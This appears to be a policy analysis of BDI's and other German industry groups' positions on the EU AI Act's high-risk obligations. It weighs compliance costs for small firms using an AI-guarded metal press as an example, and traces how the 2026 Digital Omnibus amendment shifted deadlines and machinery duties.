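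The software industry was much less happy. BSA (2026), an association of software companies, complained in September that the draft treats any system as high-risk if another company combines it with high-risk tools. This is somewhat overstated, because the Commission assesses a combination as one system only where its parts together serve a listed use, and leaves out parts that are separable. BSA's other complaint, about general-purpose systems, is better founded. The Commission considers a system high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not clearly exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

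In February, before the draft appeared, BDI had asked the Commission to review the Annex III list and, "where appropriate", remove entries. Both of its specific examples came from outside manufacturing. For life and health insurance, BDI asked that the guidelines clarify that risk assessments are generally not high-risk if they influence neither prices nor the choice of customers. This request is modest because the entry concerns assessment and pricing for individual people.

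BDI feared that hospital administration software, such as programs that allocate beds, might count as high-risk because the entry on public services covers systems that "grant" healthcare services. It proposed deleting that word and excluding organisational services such as billing and inventory management. Excluding billing and inventory management is reasonable, but bed allocation is less clearly harmless, because when beds are short, a program that assigns them may affect who gets treated first. Deleting "grant" would also affect systems that award other public benefits.

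BDI also urged the Commission to make active use of Article 6(6) and (7) and Article 7(3). Article 6(6) lets the Commission add conditions to the filter, and Article 7(3) lets it remove uses from Annex III, so both could serve BDI's aim of having fewer systems classed as high-risk. But Article 6(7) would put more systems in that class, because it obliges the Commission to delete conditions from the filter where reliable evidence shows this is necessary to maintain protection.

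## Compliance burdens for industrial companies and small firms

Suppose a small company builds metal presses that workers load by hand. It adds a camera system in which a trained neural network stops the press when a hand comes too close. If this system was high-risk, the 2021 proposal required the company, as its provider, to:

- identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and repeat the exercise throughout the system's life
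- use training and test data that were "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete"
- document the system's design, data and test results before sale, and keep the file for ten years
- build in automatic logs, so that an investigator could trace why the press failed to stop
- tell users what the system was for, how accurate it was and where it might fail
- design it so that people could supervise and interrupt it
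- make it suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack
- run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data and complaints
- complete a conformity assessment
- monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities

The company would not have had to register the camera system, because the EU database was for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. As the system's user, a factory that bought the press would have had to follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controlled and report serious incidents.

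### Which duties BDI criticised

In a joint 2022 paper hosted by Bankenverband, German business associations wrote that the phrase "free of errors" and the documentation requirements went too far. BDI did not criticise any individual duty in its 2021 article.

BDI was right to object to the proposal's requirement that data be "free of errors". If people label 50,000 photographs of hands for an industrial press's AI system, nobody can promise that every label is correct. A recital asked only for data "sufficiently" free of errors for the system's purpose, but the article itself had no such limit. BDI's 2023 papers do not criticise the "free of errors" wording. The adopted Act requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible".

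BDI was more worried about human oversight. In *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation*, it argued that some processes are too fast for a person to intervene, or that intervening may be dangerous, so the oversight requirement could become a "de-facto ban" on highly automated uses. The Commission's proposal required that people be able to understand the system, notice faults and switch it off, "as appropriate to the circumstances". It did not require them to approve each action, such as the emergency stop of a press, which nobody could do in time. BDI had a fair case for clearer wording, and it welcomed Parliament's clarification that oversight should depend on the context and the level of automation.

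BDI has raised concerns about technical documentation since at least July 2023, when it and BDA asked for clear and legally certain requirements. In its proposals for simplifying EU digital law, BDI (2025) called the required content too extensive and asked for templates based on examples. Templates would help small firms a great deal by showing them when their files were complete. The case for cutting the content is harder to judge, because BDI listed items such as hardware requirements and pictures of components but did not explain why an inspector investigating an accident could do without them.

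In February 2026, BDI also asked the legislators to delete the fundamental rights impact assessment that Parliament had added, arguing that it largely repeated an assessment under data protection law. BDI described it as a duty of providers, but Article 27 of the adopted Act places it on certain deployers. These are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, so few manufacturers would have to carry one out.

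### One press, two laws

Industry complained about double regulation from the beginning. ZVEI (2021) asked in August that the AI rules fit the conformity procedures manufacturers already used. The press shows how much the two laws overlapped.

Hand-loaded metal presses were on the Machinery Directive's list of especially dangerous machines. The company had therefore already assessed the hazards and compiled a technical file. It had also obtained an outside check, unless it followed harmonised standards that covered all the relevant risks. The camera system added the following work:

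| Task | Existing machinery law | Added by the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Hazards of the whole press | Hazards from the AI, such as a gloved hand it does not recognise |
| Technical file | Drawings, calculations, test reports | Design of the network, training data, accuracy tests |
| Instructions | Safe operation of the press | Accuracy and limits of the camera system |
| Data and logs | No specific rules | Data checks and automatic logs |
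| Quality management system | Only for some assessment procedures | Always |
| Conformity assessment | Outside check, or own check using standards | Same procedure, extended to the AI requirements |

The risk assessments clearly overlap, because a press that fails to stop is dangerous whatever the cause. The checks on training data do not duplicate anything, because an ordinary machine test may not reveal that the network fails to detect gloved hands if the training photographs show mostly bare ones.

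Because the AI requirements would have been part of the machinery assessment, a manufacturer would have needed only one technical file and one declaration of conformity. But the proposal gave only banks express permission to include AI risk management in their existing procedures. The adopted Act gave manufacturers this option too.

The company would therefore not have needed two certificates, but it might have had to follow two sets of standards for the same emergency stop. BDI made this stronger complaint in its 2025 paper, saying that manufacturers do not know whether the new AI standards will be compatible with those for their products. It also said that the "notified bodies", which carry out independent checks, are already under strain in some sectors.

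BDI also argued in 2025 that regulated products face some of the AI Act's most extensive duties even though they pose some of the lowest risks to fundamental rights. This argument does not account for the Act's other purpose of protecting health and safety, since an industrial press can injure workers' hands even if it poses no risk to their privacy.

### What compliance would cost a small firm

BDI warned in 2021 that the burden would deter start-ups and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs, with fewer than 250 staff), but gave no figures. The Bundesrat (2021), the chamber of Germany's state governments, shared this concern and feared that too much regulation would discourage AI specialists from founding companies.

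The Commission's cost estimates were low. It expected a provider to spend 6,000 to 7,000 euros on meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system worth about 170,000 euros, plus 3,000 to 7,500 euros on checking conformity. A user might spend another 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year on human oversight.

The study behind these estimates, by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, contains much higher figures. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the requirements would add 17 percent to the cost of a high-risk system, or about 29,000 euros for the Commission's average system, if the company had met none of them before. A new quality management system would cost 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set up and about 71,400 euros a year to maintain.

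Haataja and Bryson pointed out in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (2021) that the Commission relied on this study but excluded some categories of cost. One was the cost of a quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said that including this cost would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had such a system.

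For a firm with one high-risk product worth 170,000 euros, the estimates add up as follows:

| Cost in euros | No quality system yet | Existing quality system |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the quality system | 193,000–330,000 | 0 |
| Meeting the requirements | 28,900 | 6,000–28,900 |
| Checking conformity | 3,000–7,500 | 3,000–7,500 |
| **Initial total** | **224,900–366,400** | **9,000–36,400** |
| Maintaining the quality system, per year | 71,400 | No estimate of the extra cost |

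The totals for the firm with an existing quality system are somewhat too low, because it would still have to extend that system to cover AI. Even so, whether a firm already has a quality system affects its total far more than all the other duties together. Established machine builders often have one because their customers expect it, while young software companies may not. BDI's argument is therefore much stronger for start-ups than for most of the industry it represents.

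The figure of 300,000 euros in the German debate comes from the same study. ZVEI's May 2024 paper *Aus Fehlern lernen* states in a heading that AI regulation costs SMEs around 300,000 euros per product. The text below the heading refers to a company with 50 employees and to the first year after market approval. The figure is fair for a firm without a quality system, since it is close to the middle of the range. But ZVEI did not mention that the duties apply only to high-risk systems, and "per product" is misleading because a company sets up its quality system once. For a company with three such products, even the highest estimate is about 146,000 euros per product.

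Other figures from 2021 are less reliable. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller put the cost for a typical SME using a high-risk system at up to 400,000 euros. CEPS replied that he had probably added one year's maintenance to the highest set-up cost of a quality management system, which only providers need, not users. It also said he had apparently calculated the total for the whole economy by applying the 17 percent compliance cost to all investment in AI, whereas CEPS had assumed that a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk.

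Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, warned that the cost of a quality system would cut an average SME's profit by 40 percent. He assumed a turnover of 10 million euros and a profit margin of 10 percent. Most SMEs are much smaller. At the same margin, a firm with a turnover of 2 million euros and no existing quality system would have to spend more than a year's profit to set one up. Voss's example therefore understates the problem for very small providers, although few small firms sell high-risk AI.

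### Benefits, and evidence since 2025

Supporters of the law answer that it costs most companies nothing. The Commission's 2021 test of the effects on SMEs concluded that most would be unaffected, according to the Irish Department of Enterprise's *AI Act*. The burden would still fall on a start-up whose only product is high-risk, but the finding shows that it is concentrated on a few firms, which targeted help can reach.

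The duties also have benefits that the cost estimates leave out. For the press company, the most direct benefit would be finding out about the gloves before a worker is injured. DGB's *The German Trade Union Confederation’s Position on the EU Commission’s draft* (2021) welcomes the plan for a European framework and calls transparency about how AI works a basic requirement for good working conditions. Bankenverband's *Die Forderungen der deutschen Wirtschaft zur Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2024), another joint business paper, says that the Act gives companies and consumers certainty and creates trust in AI.

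The full cost cannot yet be measured because the high-risk duties still do not apply. The best recent evidence is qualitative and comes from *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, for which Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) conducted 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Participants reported high compliance costs, repetitive documentation and a disproportionate burden on SMEs. Some spoke of companies avoiding AI or high-risk products, as BDI had predicted in 2021, while others saw compliance as a competitive advantage. The study, which the German AI Association supported, cannot show how common these reactions are.

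SoftwareSeni's *What EU AI Act Compliance Actually Costs an SMB*, a software vendor's article, gives newer figures. It cites an industry statement that puts initial compliance at 319,000 euros and later costs at 150,000 euros a year. The initial figure is within the 2021 study's range for a firm without a quality system, so it may come from that study. The yearly figure is about twice CEPS's estimate.

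### BDI's remedies and the 2024 Act

In July 2023, BDI and BDA proposed several ways to reduce the burden on small firms without weakening the law's protective aims. They asked for explicit audit rules, so companies would know in advance what an auditor would examine. They also wanted providers to certify high-risk systems themselves, with outside checks only for especially risky uses in particular sectors. They argued that outside checks cost money, delay innovation and hardly reduce risk.

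BDI and BDA offered no evidence for the claim about risk, and the Commission had already proposed self-assessment for almost all Annex III uses. The main exception was remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For products, the proposal followed existing product law. BDI and BDA argued more convincingly that notified bodies would lack AI expertise and cause delays.

The Commission proposed that the law apply 24 months after entering into force. BDI and BDA asked for 36 months, and suggested 48 for AI in regulated products, so that companies and authorities could prepare and standards could be finished. In September, BDI called 36 months "the absolute minimum".

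The adopted Act gave companies 24 months for Annex III uses and 36 for regulated products. It also contained more help for small firms than the 2021 proposal:

- SMEs can use a simplified form for technical documentation.
- Microenterprises, with fewer than ten staff, can set up a simpler quality management system.
- Every member state must provide a regulatory sandbox, with priority and generally free access for SMEs.
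- Companies that follow the authority's guidance in a sandbox in good faith face no fines under the Act.
- Where the Act sets a maximum fine as both an amount and a share of turnover, the lower one applies to SMEs.

These measures meet much of BDI's 2021 demand for wider sandboxes. The simpler quality system addresses the largest cost in the table above, but at first only for the smallest firms.

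### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The harmonised standards then fell behind schedule. Without them, a small firm has to work out for itself which tests would prove, for example, suitable accuracy, and it may still be wrong. BDI told the legislators in February 2026 that companies would depend on up to 35 standards, and that introducing a single standard typically takes at least a year.

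The EU accepted much of this argument. In the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, the legislators wrote that the burden was "heavier than expected", which they attributed to late standards and late national preparations rather than to the duties themselves.

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III uses would have begun. It postponed those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. BDI had asked for 24 extra months. It had also called timely adoption of the whole package unrealistic and wanted the legislators to adopt the new deadlines separately. But counted from August 2024, companies now have 40 and 48 months, at least as long as BDI and BDA requested in 2023.

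BDI also won other changes. The new dates are fixed, whereas the Commission had wanted the power to trigger them. All SMEs can now use the simpler quality system, and "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the SME category, get some of the same relief. Where product law lets manufacturers assess a product themselves on the basis of harmonised standards, they can still do so even if the product contains high-risk AI.

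On product law, BDI got much less than it wanted. In its 2025 paper, it called for excluding all products in Annex I from the AI Act. As a milder alternative, which it repeated in February 2026, it proposed treating them all like the products in Section B of that annex, such as cars and aircraft, which the Act reaches only through their own sector's rules. The Act applies directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices and lifts. But BDI also warned in the 2025 paper that adding AI requirements to the rules for cars would duplicate documentation and audits, so by its own account Section B does not prevent double regulation.

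During the 2026 negotiations, Holger Lösch, BDI's deputy director general, demanded "clear guardrails instead of a second layer of scrutiny" and wanted AI already covered by machinery law excluded from the AI Act. Legislators moved only machinery to Section B. For the products that remain in Section A, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit because product law already provides equal protection.

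The legislators also refused some of BDI's smaller requests. Large companies get no general reduction in documentation requirements. Providers that use the filter for minor Annex III systems must still register them, though with less information. The amendment also leaves the definition of an AI system unchanged, so a system still doesn't have to be adaptive to qualify.

BDI's *AI Act Omnibus* (2026) is fairly positive about the political agreement of 7 May. BDI welcomed the "much-needed planning certainty" and the changes for machinery, but warned that companies in many sectors still risk overlapping requirements.

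Under the amendment, the classification rule in Article 6(1) still applies to machinery, so the press company's camera system can remain high-risk. BDI's statement that AI systems under the Machinery Regulation "will no longer be automatically classified as high-risk" is therefore incorrect. The amendment instead moves the company's duties from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add corresponding requirements there, including those on data, logs, quality management and monitoring after sale, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The company will probably still have to check its photographs for gloves, but it will have one law to follow instead of two. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.
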